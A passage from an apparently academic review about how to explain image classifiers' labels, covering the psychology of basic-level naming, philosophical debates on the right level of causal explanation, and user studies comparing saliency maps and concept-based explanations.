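$$1^4 \times 0.165 = 0.165, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 \times 0.549 = 0.034, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 \times 0.301 = 0.004$$

Dividing each value by the sum of all the values gives the top row of the table. The other rows come from the same calculation with different pictures beside the dalmatian.

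| Other two pictures | "dalmatian" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhound and squirrel | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Squirrel and elephant | 23% | 76% | 1% |
| Chair and basketball | 16% | 54% | 30% |

The target is the same dalmatian in every row. The greyhound makes "dog" ambiguous, so the longer word is worth typing. Next to a chair and a basketball, all three words identify the target, so only the effort of typing them matters.

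The full model uses typicality ratings instead of a yes-or-no fit and includes a word's frequency in the penalty for using it. For individual targets, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the words people chose. Like the simplified example, it predicts that people will use "animal" more often than they do.

In this model, people prefer the basic level because its names tend to be short and common, but that can't be the whole explanation. Rosch and colleagues compared 15 basic-level names with the corresponding general names. In nine cases the general name was the more common word, yet people almost never used it. Tanaka and Taylor also cite experiments with invented categories in which people were still fastest at the basic level when its names were no shorter or more familiar than the others. Basic-level names may even be short because people use those categories so often, a possibility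 Graf and colleagues leave open.

People also don't follow the maxim of quantity strictly. Frisson and Murphy point out that a family can call its only pet "the dog" without sounding odd, even though everyone knows it is a dog and "the animal" would identify it. A more specific word can be less neutral. If Lewis says "My Jaguar is parked outside", a listener may think he is drawing attention to his expensive car. Choe and Papafragou (2025) found that adults were more likely to guess that an invented word had a general meaning if they met it in contexts typical of general nouns.

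The basic level seems to be a default that comes from the speaker's own knowledge and that speakers abandon when it would mislead a listener. In a naming experiment by Rosch and colleagues, students looked through a packet of pictures and then wrote a name under each. In some packets, only specific names would have distinguished every picture from the rest, but students still wrote basic-level names 530 times out of 540. Nobody had to find a picture using these names, whereas in Graf and colleagues' game a listener did, and speakers became more specific when they needed to. The comparison isn't perfect, because an ambiguity is easier to notice among three pictures on a screen than among 54 in a packet.

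A good reason for an image label depends on which other label the listener has in mind, as in Miller's example of the beetle and the spider, and the speaker often has to guess what that other label is. Newman and colleagues' workers were writing for a computer, so they had little basis for guessing. This may be one reason why most of them would have explained the labels differently to a person.

### The meaning of a scene

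Labels for actions and situations can describe either the movements or their meaning. Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory (1987) concerns how people think of what they are doing, and Müller applies it to railway scenes. A label for a person standing on one leg at the edge of a railway line could be "balancing on the tracks", "on the tracks" or "risking death". The theory predicts that people will usually prefer the more abstract descriptions, because these convey what the behaviour means. They turn to the details mainly when they have trouble carrying out the action.

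Balancing on the tracks implies being on them, so by the test of implication "being on the tracks" is the more abstract description. "Risking death" doesn't fit on the same scale, because balancing on the tracks doesn't imply it. The line may be disused and the person safe. To give it as a reason, the speaker has to know something about trains that isn't in the picture. A preference for meaning can therefore lead people to interpret a scene as well as describe it more generally.

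Pictures seem to have the opposite effect. Müller reports a 2015 study by Rim and colleagues in which people put objects into narrower categories when shown pictures of them than when shown their names. This is compatible with action identification theory because the study compares pictures with words, so people could be more specific about a picture and still describe it fairly abstractly. The study also used objects, and a picture of a chair conveys less meaning than a picture of people doing something. According to Müller, research published in 2018 found that pictures of human actions bring abstract categories to mind. For example, a picture of two children eating a corncob together suggests sharing.

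So people may be concrete about the objects in a photograph and abstract about what is happening there. Workers who explained the label "eating" to a computer mentioned functional relations more often than those who explained the other labels, which fits this idea. But the evidence is indirect, because action identification theory is mainly about people's own actions, and Rim and colleagues didn't ask anyone to justify a label. Both lines of research are about how the speaker understands the scene, not what the listener needs.

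### A taste for detail

Listeners often like more detail than the maxim of quantity allows. Suppose a road is closed because an old ash tree fell across it. According to some philosophers, a good explanation leaves out the tree's age and species, because any large tree would have blocked the road. In *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) tested whether people agree. They asked participants to rate competing explanations of everyday events, and across several experiments participants preferred the concrete, detailed ones.

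One possible reason is that details help a listener imagine what happened. In *Experiential explanation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo observe that people often answer why-questions with stories full of concrete details, and argue that such stories support mental simulation. A listener who can picture an ash tree falling in a storm can also picture what would have happened if it had fallen the other way. On this view, details that made no difference to the event may still help someone think about it.

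Speakers may also have good reason to say more than seems necessary. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) argue in *When redundancy is useful* that people who give "overinformative" descriptions of objects are rationally balancing effort against informativeness. For example, even if there is no other bear in sight, "panda bear" fits the panda picture better than "bear", so the extra word gives the listener a little more certainty.

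How much detail people prefer probably depends on what they want to do. Cimpian and Keil (2017) describe research by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which people judged explanations better when the explanations supported the task at hand. Someone clearing a fallen tree from the road might want to know how thick the trunk is, while a driver looking for a detour would not.

The ratings that Bechlivanidis and colleagues collected show which explanations people like to receive, which may differ from what they would write themselves or what would help them most. A preference for detail could be a disadvantage when explaining an image label. "There is a brass lamp with a pleated shade on it" is more vivid than "there is a lamp on it", but the lamp's material and shade style are not reasons to call the table a nightstand.

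### Reasons that people work out afterwards

People can report why they chose a label only if they have some access to how they chose it. Qi and colleagues describe object recognition as automatic and unconscious. Explaining it requires people to be aware of their own thought processes, and some are better at this than others.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such choices using general ideas about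 what makes a stocking good. As evidence, they noted that people who only hear about a judgement often give the same reasons for it as those who made it.

A result from Rosch and colleagues fits this view. They asked two people to list the attributes of 20 actual examples of each of nine categories, including chairs and birds. Both people listed every attribute on the corrected lists from students who had seen only the words, and added only about one per category. So people can give the usual reasons for calling something a chair without looking at one, as we would expect if they take their reasons from memory. Relying on memory would also explain why the reasons cluster at the basic level, where people have the most to say. However, the lists could also agree because both groups described the categories correctly.

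Experiments with children show that someone can judge correctly without being able to say why. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds two pictures of the same basic-level kind of thing, such as two cats, along with an unrelated picture. The children put the right two together 99% of the time, but correctly named what the two pictures had in common only 65% of the time. The children may have lacked the words, so this is weak evidence about what adults can observe in their own minds.

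Nisbett and Wilson's critics accepted that people sometimes misreport their reasons but disputed how general the problem is. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the useful question is when people have access to their mental processes, not whether they ever do. They also objected that many of the experiments compared groups that were treated differently. A participant who has been in only one group can't know how the other behaved, so can't be expected to report the difference. The stocking study has another weakness. A shopper who works from left to right and keeps the latest pair unless an earlier one was better will usually choose a pair on the right, but could truthfully deny having cared about position.

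In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to at the time, as when they think aloud while solving a puzzle, but are less reliable when asked later about things they never attended to. This gives little reason to trust the explanations people give for their answers on easy images, because a person who names a lemon within a second has probably attended to the lemon and not to the steps of recognising it. There is more reason to trust their explanations of slow decisions, such as whether a small table in the corner of a bedroom counts as a nightstand, because the person may have looked for a bed and a lamp before answering.

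A reason someone works out afterwards can still be true. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people will be right when the real cause is also the obvious one. The stripes are a good guess for why a person recognised a zebra. As with the yellow shovel, changing the picture would test the guess. Researchers could remove the stripes and see whether people still say "zebra".

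## Is there a best level in principle?

How people explain their own judgements doesn't settle how anyone should explain a classifier's. Philosophers have looked for a general standard for choosing the level of an explanation, and they often test their proposals on an example that Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet tile and pecks at it.

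One explanation for the pigeon's peck is that the tile was scarlet. A more abstract one is that the tile was red. A still more abstract one is that the pigeon met something stimulating, meaning here that it saw something red, or someone tickled it or offered it food, any of which would have made it peck. All three explanations are true. The philosophers in this debate mostly agree that "red" is the best, because "scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference and "something stimulating" gives little information about what happened. They disagree about which principle justifies that verdict. Brian Weatherson named this the Goldilocks problem in 2012.

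### What would have happened otherwise

According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. At a minimum, it needs a true statement about some factor, such as the tile's colour, and a rule connecting that factor to the outcome. The rule must give the correct outcome for the actual case and for at least one intervention that would have changed the outcome. An intervention is a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor, such as repainting the tile green.

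Many explanations meet this minimum, so Woodward adds another standard, proportionality. A proportional explanation describes the cause in enough detail to show when the outcome would and wouldn't have occurred, and leaves out distinctions that don't affect the outcome. "Because it was scarlet" naturally suggests a contrast with every other colour, and so wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson tile. A list of every shade with the pigeon's response to each would be accurate, but it would separate dozens of reds that the pigeon treats alike. "Because it was red" is accurate and draws only the distinction that affects the pigeon's response.

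Woodward later dropped the complaint about unnecessary distinctions, after an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If $Y$ is 6 whenever $X$ is 3 or 22, it seems fine to say that $Y$ was 6 because $X$ was 3. Replying to Chris Hitchcock in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward describes proportionality as the extent to which a causal claim represents everything about the cause that is relevant to the effect. This definition still counts against "scarlet" but no longer against the long list of shades.

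### Why stop at "red"?

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that proportionality either fails to choose a level or chooses one that is far too abstract. The outcome depends on which alternatives an explanation includes. Suppose we say the pigeon pecked because the tile was scarlet rather than cyan. This explanation is true, draws no unnecessary distinctions and pairs each response with exactly one colour. It meets Woodward's original standard as well as "red rather than some other colour" does.

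We could rule out "scarlet or cyan" by requiring an explanation to cover as many possible circumstances as it can. "Scarlet or cyan" leaves out green and crimson, so "red" does better. But the same requirement favours "something stimulating" over "red". The table shows what each explanation predicts if we read it as a complete rule for when the pigeon pecks.

| Situation | What happens | "Scarlet" | "Red" | "Red, tickling or food" |
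|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tile | Peck | Peck | Peck | Peck |
| Crimson tile | Peck | No peck | Peck | Peck |
| Green tile | No peck | No peck | No peck | No peck |
| Green tile and tickling | Peck | No peck | No peck | Peck |

Only the last column is right every time. The pigeon is a typical case, since almost anything can come about in several ways. In Franklin-Hall's other example, the number of rabbits falls after the number of foxes rises. An ecologist would cite the foxes, but an explanation that covered every possibility would cite foxes, a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

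Woodward's work suggests weighing coverage against stability. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. A rule that covers both causes depends on both conditions, so "red" is more stable and might offer the best balance. Franklin-Hall replies that one can write the conditions into the cause, as in "red in good light, or food in moving air, or ...". This clumsy description covers everything and depends on no background conditions, so it is better than "red" in both coverage and stability.

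Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward's account needs a limit on which properties can count as causes, and considers two. One allows only properties that are "natural" in a deep metaphysical sense, but if we identify these by looking at what scientists cite, we only reproduce the scientists' own choices. The other, from John Campbell, gives priority to factors that people can manipulate, which would make the right level depend on the tools available at the time. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (2015) makes a proposal outside Woodward's framework that relies on a trade-off between abstraction and stability.

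### Causes that exclude each other and causes that don't

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends Woodward's account without adding a limit of this kind. Blanchard also defines abstraction by implication, so "red" is more abstract than "scarlet", and "red, tickling or food" is more abstract than "red". But these two steps affect the information in the explanation differently.

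Moving from "scarlet rather than cyan" to "red" loses no information, because anyone who knows that every non-red tile would have failed to cause a peck also knows that a cyan tile would have failed. Moving from "red" to "red, tickling or food" loses the information that repainting the tile would have been enough to prevent the peck. The broader explanation leaves open the possibility that someone was tickling the pigeon at the time, in which case it would have pecked even if the tile had been green.

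Blanchard gives an explanation credit for covering more possibilities only when they exclude those already covered. The other shades of red count because a tile can't be two colors at once, but tickling and food don't, because a pigeon can be tickled or fed while it sees red. This removes Franklin-Hall's argument for the broadest explanation, but doesn't yet make "red" a better one.

Blanchard adds a principle of specificity. If changing A would have changed the outcome but changing B or C would not, an explanation that cites only A is better, other things being equal, than one that cites "A or B or C". "Red, tickling or food" suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck, but there was no tickle. The principle doesn't favour "scarlet" over "red", because whichever shade of red the tile had, changing it to a non-red colour would have prevented the peck.

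The same reasoning applies to a window that breaks when Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 metres per second, if any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than "3.8 metres per second", because the speeds exclude each other. It is also better than "faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off", because the rock throw and the bomb could both happen.

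Blanchard limits this solution to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of everything that makes them peck is a good answer. The list that was too abstract as a local explanation can therefore be right as a global one, so even on this account the best level depends on the question. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*, notes that proportionality is an intuitive idea but has been difficult to state clearly and consistently, and lists several philosophers who doubt that it helps.

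### From the pigeon to the classifier

Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, applied this debate to classifiers in 2022. Let $b(x)$ be the classifier's output for input $x$. An explanation of the output for $x_1$ is a rule $G$ that comes close enough to the classifier on $x_1$ and on at least one input $x_2$ with a different output:

$$G(x_1) \approx b(x_1), \qquad G(x_2) \approx b(x_2), \qquad b(x_1) \neq b(x_2)$$

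The rule concerns explanations of the classifier, not of the world. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but if a program calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's output.

For the shovel labelled "banana", Buijsman prefers "mostly yellow" to a list of yellow pixels because it probably gives the right answer for a larger number of altered pictures. To keep explanations from becoming too abstract, he uses Blanchard's idea of specificity. "It contains medium-sized objects" may be a true reason for the label "living room", but "it contains a table" is better. Tables, chairs and lamps can appear together, so the vaguer reason suggests changing objects that may have played no part in the label.

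He concludes that saliency maps are useful but aren't full explanations. A map shows which pixels mattered, but not how the output depends on them or what alternative image would get a different label. It can still reveal a fault. If a map shows that a classifier meant to detect tanks relies on the sky, an engineer knows something is wrong without needing a rule. A map can also prompt someone to find the rule. When maps for the tench, a freshwater fish, kept highlighting fingers, people could work out that anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

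The line between a map and an explanation is less sharp than this suggests. In the goldfinch example, covering the wing lowered the probability of "goldfinch" from 0.90 to 0.30. If another label then scores highest, the table of attributions applies to both the actual picture and an altered one with a different output, which is all the definition requires. The rule is very narrow, since it applies only to patches on one photograph, so the explanation is shallow, but it is still an explanation. A heatmap without the numbers doesn't meet the definition, because its colours don't show whether covering the wing would change the label.

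The pigeon case is also easier than that of a classifier because it stipulates that the bird pecks at red and no other colour, so a rule based on "red" is always right about colour. A rule based on "mostly yellow" is surely wrong sometimes, because the classifier must have given other labels to many yellow things. A rule with a long list of exceptions would be more accurate but less abstract. Buijsman values both accuracy and coverage, and suggests that a smaller, less accurate set of rules may explain more than a larger one, but doesn't say how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

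Buijsman also favors rules that cover more than one classifier. "Training rewards any feature that tends to go with the label" explains why a tench classifier relies on fingers and why a hiring system might reject women for engineering jobs. An engineer can infer from this rule that they should collect pictures of tench without fingers, which they couldn't infer from "it relies on fingers" alone. But other classifiers count only if they are relevant to the one in question, and Buijsman leaves open how to define relevance.

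### Understanding without a stated rule

A set of concept images doesn't qualify as an explanation if an explanation has to contain a rule, but people often learn a rule from examples without anyone stating it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives an account of how this works in *True Enough* (2017). An example has countless features but draws attention to only some of them. A paint company's sample card has a size, a shape and a colour, but a customer who knows how such cards work ignores the size and shape and can then pick out other things of that colour. Being able to do so is at least part of understanding what the sample is an example of.

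On this view, an explanation's terms needn't have the same level of abstraction as its medium. A drawing of a beak has to show the beak at a particular angle, but it can still convey an abstract property by teaching someone what beaks have in common.

It is hard to make sure people notice the right features. Roger Tory Peterson illustrated his bird guides with simplified drawings because photographs include accidents of light and pose and other clutter that a drawing can leave out. Photographs that a classifier labels "robin" have the same problem. A viewer will probably assume the red breast matters, even if the classifier relies on the lawn. A saliency map can rule out the lawn or the bird, but it doesn't show which property of the remaining region the classifier uses. Images generated to maximise the score for "robin" leave out many irrelevant details, but they can look so strange that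 viewers struggle to relate them to real photographs.

Elgin and Woodward can both be right here. Someone who learns from examples to predict new cases has acquired a rule, whether or not they can state it. But examples challenge the assumption that the rule must appear in the explanation. If the rule can form in the reader's mind instead, whether a picture explains a decision depends partly on who is looking at it.

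### Measuring explanations by their length

Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to define the best level mathematically. They begin with what they consider a counterexample to Blanchard's principles. A pigeon pecks at red and at yellow but at no other colour, and "redow" means either red or yellow. "Redow" is more abstract than "red", and specificity doesn't count against it because red and yellow exclude each other. Blanchard's principles therefore favour the explanation "it pecked because the tile was redow". Lemeire and Buijsman think two separate explanations are better, one for red tiles and one for yellow.

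The pigeon might instead peck at any bright colour. "Because the tile was brightly coloured" then seems a better explanation than "because it was bright red, or bright orange, or bright yellow", even though "brightly coloured" also covers several colours. Lemeire and Buijsman suggest that the difference lies in the number of tests. A common way of coding colours uses one number for brightness, so a single threshold picks out everything bright, whereas "redow" needs one test for red and another for yellow.

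Their judgement about "redow" is open to dispute. If the pigeon also pecks at yellow, "because it was red" wrongly suggests that a yellow tile would have failed, the same fault that counted against "scarlet". Someone who wants to stop the pecking has good reason to ask for an explanation that names both colours.

To make the idea precise, they use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of zeros and ones:

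$$K(x) = \min\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a computer, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. A typical random string of 1,000 bits has a complexity of around 1,000, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. A string that repeats "0001" 250 times has a far lower complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. The complexity of a set is the length of the shortest program that can check whether something belongs to it. For the black squares of a large chessboard, the program can check whether the row and column numbers add up to an even number instead of listing every square.

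A set $S$ can be split if it consists of two smaller sets, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that together take no more description than the whole:

$$K(S) \overset{+}{=} K(S_1) + K(S_2 \mid p^*_{S_1})$$

The last term is the extra length needed to describe $S_2$ given the shortest program for $S_1$. The plus sign means the two sides are equal apart from a constant.

Suppose, using invented lengths, that a test for red takes 40 bits and a test for food takes 60. A program that recognises "red or food" needs both tests, about 100 bits in all, so the set splits into red things and food without adding length. A test for squares might take 30 bits. Splitting the squares into small and large ones requires specifying a size, which might take another 20. The small squares alone then take 50 bits, more than the 30 for all squares, so this split adds length. Lemeire and Buijsman conclude that the set of squares can't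 be split.

The best explanation for an input's label is a set of inputs with that label that includes the input, can't be split, and isn't contained in a larger set that meets these conditions. For the original pigeon and the scarlet tile, the set of scarlet things can't be split, but neither can the larger set of red things. Adding food to the red things gives a set that can be split, so the best explanation is "red". If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, the best explanation would be "scarlet", because other reds wouldn't cause pecking. For the pigeon that pecks at red and yellow, the best explanation of a peck at a red tile is "red". For the one that pecks at anything bright, it is "bright", because separating the colours would take extra description.

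An explanation can also combine properties. If the pigeon pecks only at large red rectangles, the set of things it pecks at is the overlap of large things, red things and rectangles, and combining these three descriptions gives the description of the whole set. Under the definition, "polygon" can't be added as another property, because every rectangle is a polygon.

### Where the measure breaks down

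No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If we find a program that outputs a string, we know the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but in general we can't prove that no shorter program exists. Lemeire and Buijsman reply that the shortest program is clear in simple cases and that we can still compare candidates. Their reply works for squares and pigeons. But for a neural network with millions of weights, nobody knows how short a description of the images it labels "banana" could be, so nobody can show that a set of them doesn't split.

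A more serious problem is that the theory ignores the constant. A fixed number of bits hardly matters for very long strings, but it does matter for something as short as a test for red. Suppose we put all the red things in some standard order and split off the first one. The instruction "all but the first" takes the same few bits for any set. If we ignore those bits, the set of red things splits after all, and so does every other set with more than one member. The literal definition therefore allows only sets with one member, which makes the exact picture of the shovel the best explanation of the "banana" label.

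Lemeire and Buijsman clearly don't intend this, and the obvious fix is to count the bits and set a tolerance. The tolerance has to be large enough to cover the bits for the "or" that joins red to food, but too small to cover those for "all but the first". Whether such a tolerance exists depends on the programming language.

Once small increases in description length count, the definition may also go wrong in the other direction. The classifier itself is a program that recognises everything it labels "banana". If it uses the same internal features for all these pictures, dividing them into yellow ones and others makes the description longer, so the whole set may not split. The best explanation would then be that the picture is of the kind that this classifier labels "banana", which is true of every such picture and explains nothing.

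There may also be several maximal sets, as Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge when they speak of "one of" them. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red and at any triangle, and we show it a red triangle. The set of red things and the set of triangles both qualify, and neither contains the other. So the definition doesn't always pick out one best explanation. This is a minor defect, since each property was enough by itself to make the pigeon peck, and a good answer could mention both.

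### A best level for whom?

The choice of language can change which explanation is best. Suppose the tiles come only in the eight colours that a screen can make by switching its red, green and blue light fully on or off. For red, only the red light is on. For yellow, the red and green lights are on and the blue is off. "Redow" therefore needs two conditions, "red light on" and "blue light off", while "red" needs a third, "green light off". In this language, "redow" is the simpler property, and splitting it would take extra description. By their measure, the best explanation is now the one that Lemeire and Buijsman designed it to reject. Image classifiers also receive their pictures as red, green and blue values.

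The shortest descriptions of the same thing in two languages provably differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. This limit is too loose to help here, because a program that translates light values into colour names is longer than the one condition at stake. Franklin-Hall had already observed that whether a property looks like a list of alternatives depends on the language used to describe it.

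Lemeire and Buijsman give an example that suggests the same conclusion. If researchers recorded the pigeon's brain and found that red, tickling and food all set off the same process before it pecks, "something stimulating" would have a single test. The standard example of an explanation that is too abstract would then be a good explanation for somebody with an electrode. In an image classifier, "this unit in the last layer is active" may be equally brief for an engineer who can read the unit, but it is no use to someone who has only the photograph.

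If the best level depends on the language of description, no single level is best for everybody, because people differ in what they can recognise directly. Some levels are still better than others, because the classifier determines which label each picture gets, and an explanation that predicts the wrong labels is wrong in any language. But many explanations can be accurate about the same pictures, and the measure can rank them only after someone has chosen a language.

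People's goals matter too. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, imagine that one brand of cigarette causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. Proportionality favours an explanation that mentions the brand, because the brand makes a difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 15% for smokers of that brand, 14% for other smokers and 1% for non-smokers. For someone who would give up smoking at either of the higher figures, "smoking" is detailed enough, even though it leaves out a real difference. A person who intends to keep smoking might well want to know the brand.

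Even on Blanchard's account, the best explanation can depend on what the listener knows. If two colleagues know that their laboratory has one red triangle and one red square, and the pigeon would have pecked at either, "the pigeon saw the red triangle" is a better explanation for them than "it saw something red", because they can tell from it which object to change.

In a comment on Kinney and Lombrozo's essay, Woodward argues that proportionality is an ideal that applies other things being equal, and that a coarser description sometimes loses almost nothing. For a thin gas, temperature and pressure preserve virtually everything about the motion of the molecules that matters to other thermodynamic properties. If a few concepts preserved virtually everything in a photograph's pixels that matters to the label, everyone who wanted to predict the label could use them. So far they don't. In the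 HU-MCD example, about a third of what counted towards the label belonged to no concept.

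## Which level helps people predict or check a classifier?

Someone who understands why a classifier labelled a shovel "banana" should be able to predict which other photographs it will label "banana". Researchers can test this by showing people some of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and asking them to predict its decisions on new images. Other experiments ask people to find the attributes a classifier relies on, choose the better of two classifiers, or decide whether to accept a label. These tasks have right answers, so researchers can measure how well people do them.

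Ratings of how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation seems measure preference, which can be a poor guide to performance. In one experiment with an AI system that was right only half the time, participants who trusted it less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally performed better. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in pilot studies judged a classifier fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so asking for that judgement would not have shown whether an explanation had revealed the bias.

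Several of the experiments used convolutional networks designed in 2014 or 2015. What people can learn from an explanation depends partly on what the network has learned, so the results may not apply to current classifiers.

### Predicting decisions from saliency maps

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 crowd workers learn to predict a classifier's labels. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's labels, predicted its labels for seven new images, and repeated this twice with further images. One group saw no explanations. Six groups each saw saliency maps from a different method alongside the training images. A control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye, computed without the classifier. Nobody saw explanations during the tests, because a map can give away a label without teaching anyone how the classifier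 works.

Colin and colleagues tested classifiers on three pairs of classes. For each pair, about 240 people passed the attention checks, roughly 30 per group. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, which was snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the examples, so knowing about dogs didn't help. The second distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it was also wrong on half of the examples.

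The researchers scored each method by its utility, the average accuracy of people who saw its explanations divided by the average accuracy of people who saw none. Without explanations, people correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 61.6% of the time. People who saw Grad-CAM explanations were right 82.5% of the time, so its utility was 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. Covering one part of the image at a time scored 1.22, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored 1.20. All three methods were significantly better than no explanation.

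For leaves, only the plain gradient (1.13), SmoothGrad (1.13) and integrated gradients (1.11) improved significantly on the baseline. The plain gradient was one of the least useful methods for huskies. The difference may be because a coarse Grad-CAM map is enough to mark a snowy background, whereas the veins and edges of a leaf need finer detail. For foxes, no method beat the baseline, and Grad-CAM's utility was only 0.90.

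Colin and colleagues found that neither faithfulness nor complexity explained the failure with foxes. The fox maps were as faithful as those for the other two tasks, as measured by the deletion test, and in those other tasks the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. The fox maps were also no more complex, judging by the size of their compressed JPEG files, a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Simpler maps did tend to be more useful for huskies.

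Colin and colleagues found a better fit with a third measure, the visual similarity between the regions highlighted for the two classes, which they estimated with a program that approximates human judgements. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were, and for foxes the regions looked very alike with every method. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer learns that ears matter but not whether the classifier uses their width, their colour or the shape of their tips.

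The goldfinch table illustrated this gap between place and property. The correlation is only suggestive, because it depends heavily on differences between three tasks that also differ in other ways. But it leads to the prediction that explanations showing the property should help with the foxes.

### Concepts on the same tasks

Fel and colleagues tested that prediction by adding concept-level explanations to the benchmark. One group of participants saw only CRAFT's concept images, a second also saw a heatmap for each concept, and a third saw concepts from ACE, the older method that groups superpixels. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

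| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concept images only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concept images and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky result is the best evidence that concepts can help people predict a classifier. It also supports combining levels, because concept images alone were only about two points better than Grad-CAM, and adding heatmaps raised accuracy by almost ten more points. For leaves, the full version of CRAFT was barely better than the plain gradient, while ACE roughly equalled one saliency map and was worse than the rest.

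With the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that maps failed there only because they don't show the property, but it is not conclusive. The concept images for the two foxes may also have looked alike, or may have missed what the classifier used.

Fel and colleagues report exactly the same figures as Colin and colleagues for no explanation and for saliency maps. They therefore seem to have compared their new participants with groups from the earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to all the conditions. Crowd workers recruited at different times may differ in ability or effort, though probably not by enough to explain a gain of 33 points.

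Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later got a very different result in *VisionLogic*, when they reran the benchmark to test their own method. VisionLogic finds a small set of features in the network's last layer that is enough to reproduce the label. It then blurs parts of the image until a feature switches off, and draws boxes around the parts whose blurring switched it off. The leaf photographs were no longer available, so Geng and colleagues replaced them with photographs of otters and beavers. After screening, 465 people remained, in groups of 18 to 45.

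| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Control map | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

With CRAFT's explanations, people's accuracy at predicting the husky and wolf classifier fell from 94.5% in the first experiment to 60.5% in the second. The new figure is not significantly lower than accuracy without explanations, but CRAFT's earlier advantage is gone. The most likely cause is how Geng and colleagues displayed the concepts. They marked the regions found by each method with boxes so that differences in presentation wouldn't affect the comparison, but this may have removed the concept images that had helped Fel and colleagues' participants see what the regions had in common. The photographs had changed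 too. Without explanations, people predicted the fox classifier correctly 60% of the time in the first experiment and 86% in the second, so the two versions of the fox task can't have been equally hard.

VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation for huskies. For otters it beat ACE and CRAFT, but its lead over no explanation was not significant after Geng and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. For foxes there were no significant differences. Because participants saw boxes, the husky result doesn't show that naming or illustrating a property is better than marking a place. It may show that marking the right place matters, which would fit VisionLogic's practice of checking each region by blurring it. CRAFT and VisionLogic each came first in an experiment run by its own developers, so an independent test would be valuable.

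### Recognising a concept and using it

Fel and colleagues also tested whether people can see what a concept's image patches have in common. They showed 36 machine learning experts and 37 non-experts five patches from images of the same class, four showing one concept and the fifth another. The experts picked out the odd one 70% of the time and the non-experts 61%, when guessing would give 20%. With the narrower concepts that CRAFT makes by splitting a broad one, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but the rise was significant only for the non-experts.

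In a second test, people saw one patch and chose whether it fitted better with the broad concept or the narrower one. Both groups of participants chose the narrower concept about 75% of the time. We should expect this from any sensible way of splitting a concept, since the patches in the narrower one resemble each other more. The result suggests that the narrower concept describes the patch better, but doesn't show that it helps anyone predict a label.

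The matching tasks of Grobrügge and colleagues and of Elisha and colleagues have the same limitation. Someone can recognise that several patches show jeans without knowing whether jeans raise the score for "chain saw", lower it, or matter only when the picture also shows a blade. People need to recognise a concept to use it, but an experiment has to test separately whether they can use it.

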